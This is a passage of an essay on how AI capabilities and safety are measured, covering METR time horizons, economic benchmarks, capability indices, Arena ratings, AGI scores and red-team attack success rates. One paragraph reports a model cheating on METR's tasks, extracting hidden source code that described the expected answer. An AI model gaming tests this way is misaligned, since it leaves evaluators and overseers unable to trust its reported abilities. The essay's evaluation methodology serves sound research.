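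On coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. This creates a problem for a score in human hours, because if a model produces a faster program than any of the people did, there is no human time for that result. Longer tasks also take many hours of skilled work to calibrate. Timing three people on each of 40 tasks that last 30 hours takes 3,600 hours, even if everybody succeeds.

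Work without a checkable answer is even harder to put on the scale. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks from the update. METR had models design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the results depend on somebody's judgement of quality, which cannot be obtained by timing the work.

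Models can also pass a task without solving it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts. Counting them as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures, and neither the unit nor the formula determines which is right. Counting them as successes is hard to defend if the score is supposed to measure the ability to do the work.

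### Hours outside the test suite

A time horizon is useful only where the time a task takes humans predicts whether AI succeeds at it. That relationship is looser than the law Campbell required for density, and it does not hold everywhere. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR itself found only a low correlation on video-understanding tasks. They also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

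The formula still gives a number of minutes in such cases. A model with a = 0.3 and b = 0.05 again has a horizon of 2⁶ = 64 minutes, but it succeeds on 53% of 15-minute tasks and 48% of 4-hour tasks, so task length makes almost no difference. If a rises to 0.4, success on 64-minute tasks rises only from 50% to 52.5%, but the horizon quadruples to 256 minutes, so publishing the horizon alone would make a small improvement look large.

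Even where the regularity holds, hours measured on one set of tasks do not apply to another. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. In METR's follow-up work, AI performance dropped substantially when the scoring was holistic instead of automatic.

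Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, projects horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data for matching models, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a projected horizon of eight hours corresponds to about 15 minutes of the company's own work.

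This comparison is a strong reason not to plan staff numbers from METR's chart. It is weaker evidence against the chart itself, because Naam tested a projection from another index rather than METR's measurements, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in more than length. METR had already warned that an 8-hour horizon does not mean eight hours of an experienced employee's work. The two sets of figures can both be right if each is the horizon for a particular kind of task.

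### Scores in money and paid work

Dollars may not solve this problem, although they seem to measure what work is worth to the people who pay for it. Three well-known benchmarks of economic performance produce different kinds of number.

| Benchmark | What the main score is | What determines success |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | An amount of simulated money | The rules of the simulation |
| Remote Labor Index | A share of freelance projects | Evaluators acting as a client would |
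| GDPval | A share of comparisons won or tied | Experts' preferences between two pieces of work |

In Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, an AI model runs a simulated vending-machine business. It orders stock, sets prices and pays its costs, and its score is the money it ends up with. The money is simulated too, and the designers decide how demand responds to prices and how suppliers behave. A large balance is therefore evidence of skill at running this simulated business, but only indirect evidence about running a real one.

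The score also depends on where the evaluator puts the zero. If two models start with 500 dollars and finish with 1,000 and 2,000, the second has twice the first's balance but three times its profit. An average also omits risk. A model that makes 6,000 dollars in half its runs and nothing in the others averages 3,000, the same as a model that makes 3,000 every time. Most small business owners would prefer the steady model, so the average in dollars is not their utility function.

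The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses projects that freelancers have completed for pay. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The main score is the share of projects that pass. Like accuracy, it is a ratio of counts, and the projects' prices do not affect it.

An evaluator can account for prices by adding up the value of the projects a model completes, but this may reverse the ranking given by the pass rate. Suppose a test has nine projects worth 100 dollars each and one worth 9,100. A model that completes only the nine small projects has a pass rate of 90% but earns 9% of the total value. A model that completes only the large one has a pass rate of 10% but earns 91% of the value.

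The prices give each project a value that the evaluator did not invent, though they depend on local wages and on how well the freelancer bargained. They don't measure how much a client would lose from a mistake, or how hard the project is for an AI. The total also doesn't measure what the AI would earn in a market, because clients would soon stop paying 9,100 dollars for a project if software could do it for 20 dollars.

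GDPval, from OpenAI, covers work such as legal documents and engineering plans from many occupations. Experts in each occupation compare an AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the AI's work or rate the two as equal. Despite the name, it is not an amount of money or a share of gross domestic product.

That share depends partly on how the evaluator treats ties. An AI that wins 30 comparisons in 100, ties 30 and loses 40 scores 60% if a tie counts as a win, 45% if it counts as half a win and 30% if it counts as nothing. The share also doesn't reflect the size of each loss, so a slightly clumsy memo and a contract with a ruinous error each count as one loss.

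BenchCouncil's rule is hard to apply to such a score. The formula for counting wins is explicit, but each expert decides privately how to weigh accuracy, clarity and presentation. Written grading criteria would make those preferences easier to inspect, though they might leave out qualities that an experienced accountant or lawyer recognises but would struggle to list. Checking whether several experts agree is useful, but they could all miss an error that appears only when somebody uses the work.

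Comparing AI work with a rival's is also different from asking whether an employer would accept it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Two of the six led the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a high benchmark rank does not guarantee that a model will meet a particular employer's standard. An employer with different work or a lower standard might reach a different conclusion, but would need to test the models on its own tasks to find out.

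## Capability indices without a unit

A score of 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no unit, so readers can't interpret it as they would a number of hours or dollars. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale using a statistical method from educational testing, and the mathematics of that method limits what anyone can conclude from the scores.

### Ability and difficulty

Examiners sometimes need to compare students who sat different exams. Item response models let them do so by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the simplest version, a student's chance p of answering correctly depends only on the difference between the two:

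logit p = ability − difficulty

The logit is again the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Evaluators apply the same equation to AI models. On a task of difficulty 1, models F, G and H, with abilities of 0, 1 and 2, succeed 27%, 50% and 73% of the time.

If an evaluator adds 100 to every ability and every difficulty, the differences stay the same, and so do the chances of success. But if model G's ability was 1 and model H's was 2, they are now 101 and 102, so H's ability has gone from twice G's to only 1% higher. Ratios of abilities are meaningless because the zero is arbitrary, like the zero of Celsius.

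The size of the steps is arbitrary too. Since p/(1 − p) equals e raised to the power of ability minus difficulty, an evaluator can write A for e^ability and D for e^difficulty. The equation then becomes

p = A/(A + D)

| Model | Ability | Rescaled ability A | Chance of success on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 1.00 | 27% |
| G | 1 | 2.72 | 50% |
| H | 2 | 7.39 | 73% |

Both versions predict the same chance for every model on every task, so no test result can be evidence for one over the other. H's lead over G equals G's lead over F on the first scale, but is 2.7 times G's lead over F on the second. The evaluator can rescale with any other strictly increasing function, as long as the response curve changes to match. Luce and Tukey's method for loudness allows the same choice of scale, because contributions that add up on one scale multiply on another.

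Even length could be measured on a different scale. A physicist could replace every length x with eˣ and multiply the numbers when laying rods end to end. Physicists keep the usual scale because adding is simpler and ordinary lengths appear in simple laws about areas, speeds and forces. Nobody has found comparable laws that would make one scale of AI ability more natural than another.

Several useful statements remain true under any rescaling. H still ranks above G, and its predicted chance of success on each task doesn't change. H's odds of success are still 2.7 times G's on every task, easy or hard, which evaluators can check against the models' successes and failures. If H does better than G on coding but worse on history, no single ability describes the two models.

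### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the index, which Epoch AI publishes. They treat a whole benchmark as if it were one exam question and give it a slope α as well as a difficulty D. A model with capability C then has an expected score s, where

logit s = α(C − D)

Two benchmarks with no models in common can be linked through other benchmarks that share models with them. Suppose one model scores 30% on a medium test, and another scores 60% on that test and 20% on a hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1, the second model's capability is 1.25 higher, so the first model should score about 7% on the hard test, which it never took. Ho and colleagues relied heavily on such links because they had only 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations.

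Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as thermometer makers set melting ice at 0 and boiling water at 100. According to the news site ProPakistani, Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. GPT-5.5 Pro's score was about 7% higher than GPT-5's, but it would have been 50% higher if Epoch AI had set the two reference models at 0 and 100.

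Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that single values are meaningless on their own and compares the index to an IQ test. But it also calls the scale linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That claim depends on the shape of the curve relating capability to benchmark score. On a straight line, a model needs the same added capability to go from 50% to 70% as from 70% to 90%. On the curve Epoch AI uses, the second step takes 1.6 times as much. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes and found they fit about equally well, with R² values of 0.864 for the curve and 0.868 for a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The benchmark data therefore give little reason to prefer one definition of equal steps to the other.

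Some outside evidence supports the spacing. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizons (R² = 0.85), and Epoch AI reports that five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. But equal ratios of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI either, so neither scale can be used to prove that the other is spaced correctly.

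The same difference in the index also corresponds to different gains in expected score on different benchmarks. Going from 140 to 150 raises a model's expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML's machine-learning tasks, and from 25% to 72% on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

Claims about the speed of progress can also depend on the choice of scale. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. A smooth rescaling could not hide a sudden doubling, because it would stretch the scale by nearly the same factor just before and just after that date. But it could change a comparison of average speeds over several years, and their estimate comes from straight lines fitted to long periods. Their method also wrongly detected a speed-up in 38% of simulations that had none.

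Comparisons of dates are safer. If one company reaches 150 in January and another reaches it in April, the second is three months behind on any increasing scale. The direction of a gap is also safer than its size. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, measured capability gaps on the Epoch index and repeated the analysis with two others. Two of its main results kept their direction on all three indices, although one of the alternatives covered only 55% of the papers.

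Small leads on a capability index mean little because they can fall within the scores' uncertainty ranges. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.93, with an uncertainty range of 146.57 to 152.57. GPT-5's score has no range only because Epoch AI fixed it at 150.

Epoch AI presents the index as an estimate of a broad capability that helps with many tasks. If that capability exists, the index could count as a quantity with independent significance under BenchCouncil's rule. Ho and colleagues concede that a single number cannot really describe an AI's capabilities, but defend the assumption that it can as simple and useful. Claude models, for example, scored higher than expected from their estimated capability on a coding benchmark and lower on a benchmark for identifying where a photograph was taken.

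The choice of benchmarks also implicitly weights the index. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions and answers stayed the same. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy, criteria that partly reflect judgements about what matters. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Epoch AI's plan to let users choose their own benchmarks, which would help them see how much a ranking depends on the selection. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, the yearly rate of progress usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 of their units, so the overall trend is fairly robust, but the ranking of two closely matched models may not be.

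### Arena ratings

Arena, a website that began as Chatbot Arena, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their prompt and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings on the scale that chess players use. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its predicted chance of winning a vote, leaving ties aside, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 Arena points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means 91%. The median gap in *Frontier Lag*, about 94 points, corresponds to 63%. The zero is arbitrary here too, but a given difference implies the same chance of winning for every pair of models, without a separate slope for each benchmark. If one model leads a second by 100 points and the second leads a third by 100, the first should beat the third 76% of the time, which Arena can check against the votes.

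The prediction holds only for prompts and voters similar to those behind the rating. Suppose a model wins 70% of votes against a rival on coding and 40% on casual conversation. If a fifth of the prompts are about coding, it wins 46% of all votes and ranks below the rival, but if half are, it wins 55% and ranks above. A company whose staff only write code should therefore use a coding rating, if it can get one, instead of the overall rating.

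Companies can also influence which results appear. Kearns cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that selective reporting had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena. If a company tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest rating, luck will probably make that rating too high.

An Arena rating summarises voters' preferences, but the voters, like GDPval's graders, do not write those preferences down as a value function. The rating is better evidence of which answers people choose than of which are correct, because a voter may not notice a mistake that is stated confidently.

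### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The company Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average for its index instead of a fitted ability. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, which has nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories.

| Category (25% each) | Evaluations and their weights in the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | Long business projects (15%), workflows across business software (5%), questions about long professional documents (5%) |
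| Coding | Changes to open-source programs (15%), tasks in a command-line terminal (10%) |
| Science | Scientific tasks in a terminal (15%), hard problems with formulas, numbers or code as answers (10%) |
| General | Factual questions (10% for accuracy, 5% for avoiding false answers), difficult reasoning and knowledge questions (10%) |

In version 5.0, according to the AI writer Sebastian Raschka, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 in the general category, for a total of 26.0. If knowledge work counted for 40% and the others for 20% each, the total would be 29.0. If science counted for 40% instead, the total would be 23.4.

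As in any weighted sum, the weights determine how much improvement on one measure offsets a decline on another. On the factual questions, a model can offset a one-percentage-point drop in accuracy by lowering its rate of false answers by two points. A hospital might want to reverse these weights, because its staff can look up a missing answer but may act on a false one.

The rate for the business projects is less visible. Graders compare models' work, and Artificial Analysis turns the results into a chess-style rating on which GPT-5.5, at a medium setting, scores 1,000. It then subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index, as much as solving about five more of the 66 terminal tasks in the coding category. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have made the same gain worth about ten tasks without changing the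 published weight of 15%.

New versions of the index also change the scores. VentureBeat reports that the top models scored 73 before version 4.0 and 50 or below after it, because Artificial Analysis had replaced tests on which they had nearly full marks. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 in version 4.1, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 56 and GPT-5.5 with 55. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5 first with 63 in version 4.1.1, but new graders had slightly raised all scores. Part of the three-point rise in the top score may therefore have come from the grading.

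Artificial Analysis calls the index a synthesis of "overall language model intelligence" and considers it more useful for comparing models than any other metric. Usefulness is a reasonable aim, but it does not explain why business projects should count three times as much as questions about documents. The index satisfies the permissive reading of BenchCouncil's rule because its formula is explicit, but the formula does not specify whose preferences the weights express. A weighted average of nine tests is also not by itself evidence of a single property called intelligence.

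### An average of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on human mental tests. Each ability contributes up to 10% to an AGI score. GPT-4 scores 27%. GPT-5 scores 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

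*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) usefully separates the theory, which predates this dispute, from the later choices about how to adapt the tests to AI and weight the results. Psychologists' evidence, gathered from people, gives some reason to test these ten abilities but not to give each a tenth of the weight. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and describe them as one of many possible configurations.

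In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system scoring 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage still earns nine points for speed, although a system that cannot retain anything new may hardly count as intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely anticipate this objection, warning that a system could score 90% overall while having a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten results with the total.

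As with the Human Development Index, the choice of average can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system scores 90, 90 and 0 on three abilities and another scores 60, 55 and 55. The first system ranks higher by arithmetic mean (60 versus 56.7), but the second ranks higher by geometric mean (56.6 versus 0).

Which average is appropriate depends partly on how tasks combine the abilities. If the scores are percentage chances of success and each task needs only one of the three abilities, with each equally common, the first system completes 60% of the tasks and the second 56.7%. If every task needs all three and the chances are independent, the first completes none and the second about 18%. In a mix of the two kinds, the second system does better once more than about 16% of the tasks need all three abilities. A low score for one ability therefore doesn't automatically justify a severe penalty. Evaluators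 could estimate the share of tasks that need all three from real work.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes replacing the arithmetic mean with a measure that penalises uneven scores. A generalised mean raises every score to a power r, averages the results and takes the rth root. The arithmetic mean has r = 1, the harmonic mean has r = −1, and the geometric mean is the limit as r approaches 0. Fourati averages the generalised means over all values of r from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with arithmetic means of 58% (one point above GPT-5's published score) and 27%.

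GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, which should make its geometric mean zero. Fourati replaces zeros with 10⁻⁶ and gets a geometric mean of 16%. With ten abilities, a replacement a hundred times smaller would give about 10%, and one a hundred times larger would give about 25%. No test of GPT-5 can determine the right replacement. The geometric mean is also sensitive to small changes near zero. Raising memory storage from zero to 1% would increase the geometric mean from 16% to about 40%, but the arithmetic mean by only a tenth of a point.

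The new measure gives GPT-5 a score of 24%, while the arithmetic mean gives 58%. Fourati supports the new measure by noting that 24% is closer to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were 10% and 18% for two versions. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests need not match. By the same reasoning, a GPT-5 score of 60% on an easier benchmark would support the arithmetic mean.

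The definition of AGI does not depend on this dispute. As long as each ability has some weight, a system's total is 100% under any average if and only if it scores 100% on every ability. The choice of weights and average affects only how far below 100% other systems fall. The ten results are estimates of properties, while the total also reflects a preference for breadth that Hendrycks and colleagues state but do not derive from anyone's choices. The conclusion that GPT-5 does not meet the definition is therefore much firmer than the conclusion that it is 57% of the way there.

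### Measuring what tasks demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the tasks instead of the models. The researchers wrote 18 rubrics for rating the demands a question makes, such as how much logical reasoning, subject knowledge or understanding of other minds it requires. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

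A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and Zhou and colleagues checked its ratings against human ratings. They tested 15 language models, plotted how each one's success changed with the demand on each scale, and summarised each model's curves as a profile of its abilities. If a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, they would predict that the model fails because it lacks enough of the second ability.

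A model's profile doesn't depend on which other models are tested. This is an improvement on the Epoch index, where a model's score can shift when new models or results are added.

The rubrics also separate difficulty from quantity. If a model gets each of ten simple sums right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. A benchmark that requires all ten looks much harder, although none of the sums needs more mathematical ability. Zhou and colleagues therefore rate quantity on a separate scale. They found that many benchmarks also require abilities they are not supposed to test, or lack questions at some levels of the intended ability. Among the language models, knowledge depended mostly on size, while reasoning improved in models that work through a problem step by step before answering.

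Predictions based on the demand levels were better than those from two kinds of opaque statistical predictor at identifying whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. This is good evidence that the levels contain information about difficulty that carries over to unfamiliar questions. It does not show that the steps between levels are equal, since a predictor can work well with levels that record only order.

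Romero and colleagues nevertheless treat the original levels as a ratio scale, with rubrics designed so that doubling a demand halves the log-odds (logit) of success. Taken literally, this can't describe a model that goes from probable success to probable failure, because halving positive log-odds never makes them negative, so the model's chance of success would never fall below 50%.

Their own recalibration has a clearer basis. It defines a question's level as minus the logarithm of the share of people who could answer it, so zero means that everyone could. Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every level by the same number, so ratios between levels are meaningful. But these ratios describe rarity, so a person who can answer a level 4 question is not necessarily twice as able as one who can answer only a level 2 question.

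### A measurement theory for AI

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a more general solution, which would combine Luce and Suppes's representational theory of measurement, the mathematics behind probability, and the practices of metrology and psychometrics. Hardware measurements such as energy use would follow metrology, while properties such as reasoning or scheming would need methods closer to psychological testing.

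Its most practical idea is that anyone who reports a measurement would have to state four things: the objects and the relations among them, the number system, the rule that assigns the numbers, and the changes of scale that preserve the information. For the Epoch index, the objects are AI models with their benchmark results, and the rule is the fitted equation. Epoch AI would have to decide which changes of scale to permit. If the response curve is part of the definition, the permitted changes are ax + b, with a above zero. If any equally good curve is acceptable, every increasing function is permitted and only the order of the scores is meaningful.

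Perrier lists a capability score from an item response model as an example of an interval scale, which is correct only under the first of these answers. The disclosure rule is useful because it would expose this assumption.

Another part of the programme is much less demanding. Perrier would define anything observable about an AI as a measurable function, which is roughly a rule that assigns numbers in a way that lets us talk about their probabilities. This excludes a vague notion of "understanding" until someone specifies how to assign numbers to it. But subtracting dollars from percentage points is also a measurable function, so the definition would still allow many bad metrics.

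The programme is an outline and has produced no measurements. Perrier leaves open whether AI models can be ranked by general capability, since one model may be better than another at some tasks and worse at others. Researchers could begin by finding groups of tasks on which one model consistently outperforms another, and publish a single score only for those groups.

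## AI safety scores

Safety is harder to score than capability. The worst failures are rare, so a test may contain none of them. People also disagree about which replies count as failures and how much each one matters.

Most safety scores start from a proportion, such as the share of harmful requests an AI model complies with. Like accuracy, this is a legitimate quantity. But evaluators can get very different proportions for the same model without making an arithmetic mistake.

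### When attack success rates can be compared

Red teamers, who deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave, often report an attack success rate, the share of their attacks that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for using these rates to decide which system is safer. The rates must estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. For example, if 65% of patients survive for two years on a new drug and 40% survive for three years on the old one, both figures may be correct, but they don't show that the new drug is better, because they cover different periods.

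Published safety research contains similar comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one in which two methods had success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method succeeded on a request if the most promising of 392 replies was harmful, while the second had only one reply per request. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. The difference in success rates is therefore little evidence that the first method is better.

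They also measured the effect of repetition alone. They repeated each request 50 times on a model that another study had ranked among the safest of eight, and got at least one harmful reply for 83% of requests. The best of the 17 methods in that study had reached 88%, although with a different judge.

The choice of requests matters too. That study used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' rules, but one asked for tips on adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of its ten requests about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbade. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. The study counts answers to those two as failures, even though a model that answers them is behaving properly.

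Somebody also has to decide which replies are harmful, and evaluators often leave this to another AI model. Let α be the true share of harmful replies, T the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and F the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. On average, the measured rate is then

T × α + F × (1 − α)

Suppose half of the replies from each of two systems are harmful. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right about 80% of the replies in both cases, but the second system looks much less safe. An evaluator who knows T and F for each system can solve the equation for α, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge separately on every system.

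False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful and the judge catches every harmful reply but wrongly flags 2% of the others, the measured rate is 2.1%, about 21 times the true rate of 0.1%.

Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a success rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while an AI judge gave Haiku 64% and Sonnet 36%. Neither ranking deserves much trust until somebody has checked both judges against careful human decisions.

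In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between judges. Caban did not choose the papers at random, so the share may differ in the wider literature. Correcting for chance is especially important in safety tests, because two judges who each label a random 1% of replies harmful will agree about 98% of the time.

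Even a perfect judge needs a definition of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a definition that counts a reply as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply this definition without error, and the resulting rate would satisfy BenchCouncil's rule as easily as a serious measure of harm would.

### Repeated attempts and rare failures

Suppose a model complies with a forbidden request 1% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 63% is more relevant when a determined attacker needs only one answer, and the 1% is more useful for estimating the total number of harmful replies.

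The calculation assumes that every request has the same 1% chance of succeeding. If the model instead always complies with one request in 100 and never with the others, the share of requests that succeed at least once stays at 1% however often each is repeated.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that about 20% of single replies were harmful under most of the settings they tried, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts differed considerably between settings. An evaluator should therefore report the number of attempts, and preferably success rates for several numbers of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, specifies one attempt for the measure of safeguards against chemical misuse in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. On that measure, attackers succeed 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. These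 figures alone are not enough to calculate the chance of success in 100 attempts.

Even a test with no failures doesn't show that the true failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the test rules out only rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence. A rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 harmful replies to a million similar requests. To rule out rates above one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure.

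Even that result would apply only to requests like those in the test, and attackers look for requests that the testers missed. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that none did as well under attack as on its ordinary safety test. But a single harmful reply proves the failure is possible, so red teaming can be useful even when nobody calculates a rate.

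### Averages and limits

Evaluators usually test several kinds of harm and average the results. The table shows how often two invented models refuse harmful requests in five categories.

| | Four less serious categories | Gravest category | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 99% in each | 99% | 99% |
| Model K | 100% in each | 95% | 99% |

Models J and K each give 50 harmful replies across five categories of 1,000 requests. Model J gives ten in each category, while model K gives all 50 in the most serious category, which might be help with biological weapons.

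The geometric mean, which the United Nations adopted to stop strong results from fully offsetting weak ones, hardly helps here. It gives model J 99% and model K 98.98%, because it penalises a low score heavily only when it is far below the others. Giving the most serious category ten times the weight of each other category works better, lowering model K's average to 96.4%. But a model could still make up for complying with one more request in 100 about biological weapons by refusing ten more in 100 for, say, pirated films.

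Many people would reject that exchange, whatever the rate. They could instead set a limit for each category, such as at most 1% harmful replies in the most serious one. Model J meets this limit, but model K fails it no matter how well it does in the other categories. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, combines a minimum standard for a model's safeguards with a ranking by how many dollars it costs to defeat them.

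Someone who sees only the 99% cannot apply such a limit. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues more generally that evaluators must preserve the detail a later decision will need, because an average can erase it. The results for each category are therefore worth publishing even when most readers look only at the average.

Limits have drawbacks too. A limit of 1% passes a model that fails 0.9% of the time and rejects one that fails 1.1% of the time, although a test of 1,000 requests could easily put them in the wrong order. A limit also doesn't rank the models that pass. And a model can meet every limit on harmful replies by refusing all requests, so evaluators also need a limit on refusals of harmless requests. These two kinds of limit conflict in practice, since Desai and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse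 more harmless ones.

BenchCouncil's rule does not settle whether a safety score should use an average or limits. A formula that gives a model 1 if it meets every limit and 0 otherwise is as explicit a value function as a weighted sum. To choose between them, the evaluator has to ask which trade-offs the people affected would accept.

### Expected harm

An evaluator could multiply the probability of each harm by its severity and add the results, instead of choosing a weight for each category. For example, the expected number of deaths that a model causes in a year is meaningful in its own right. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities that followed a conference of AI scientists, states that the main goal of risk assessment is to understand the severity and likelihood of harm.

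But both are often poorly known. Suppose a model's failures lead to 1,000 frauds a year at an average cost of $1,000, for a total of $1 million. The model might also help somebody cause a disaster costing $10 billion. If the yearly probability of that is one in 100,000, it adds $100,000 to the expected harm, for a total of $1.1 million. If it is one in 1,000, it adds $10 million, for a total of $11 million. No ordinary test of refusals can determine which total is closer to the truth.

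Such a test measures only one part of the probability of harm, which also depends on how many people try to misuse the model and whether its replies are good enough to use. A model that complies with 2% of requests but gives useless instructions may be less dangerous than one that complies with 0.5% and gives excellent ones.

Assigning severities also reintroduces preferences. Deaths can be added to deaths, but adding them to financial losses or breaches of privacy requires a judgement about how bad each is, much as the total radiation dose does. Expected harm also lets fewer frauds offset a higher chance of disaster, an exchange that limits prevent. Someone who rejects that exchange would still want a limit even if every probability were known exactly.

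Song and colleagues note that, for now, organisations often define their risk thresholds through measurable indicators such as evaluation results. They call quantitative risk assessment an important open research area, partly because better estimates would reduce the need for large safety margins. Until those estimates exist, a limit with a large safety margin is easier to defend than a precise figure for expected harm. But organisations still need rough estimates of harm to set the limit.

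### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety score may also rise simply because models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing* with 26 chat models. They combined the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks into one score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71%). They then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark, where higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means they are opposite.

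| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids social stereotypes | −37% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

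Scores on around half of the benchmarks in the study largely tracked the models' capability. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such capability gains as progress in safety. The models are now old, so the individual figures are mainly of historical interest.

One of their examples does not depend on which models are tested, because the problem lies in the formula. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, and so on for every level of confidence. Researchers sometimes use the Brier score to compare models' calibration. It averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Its score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, so its score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.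 Both are perfectly calibrated, and the first scores better only because it is more accurate.

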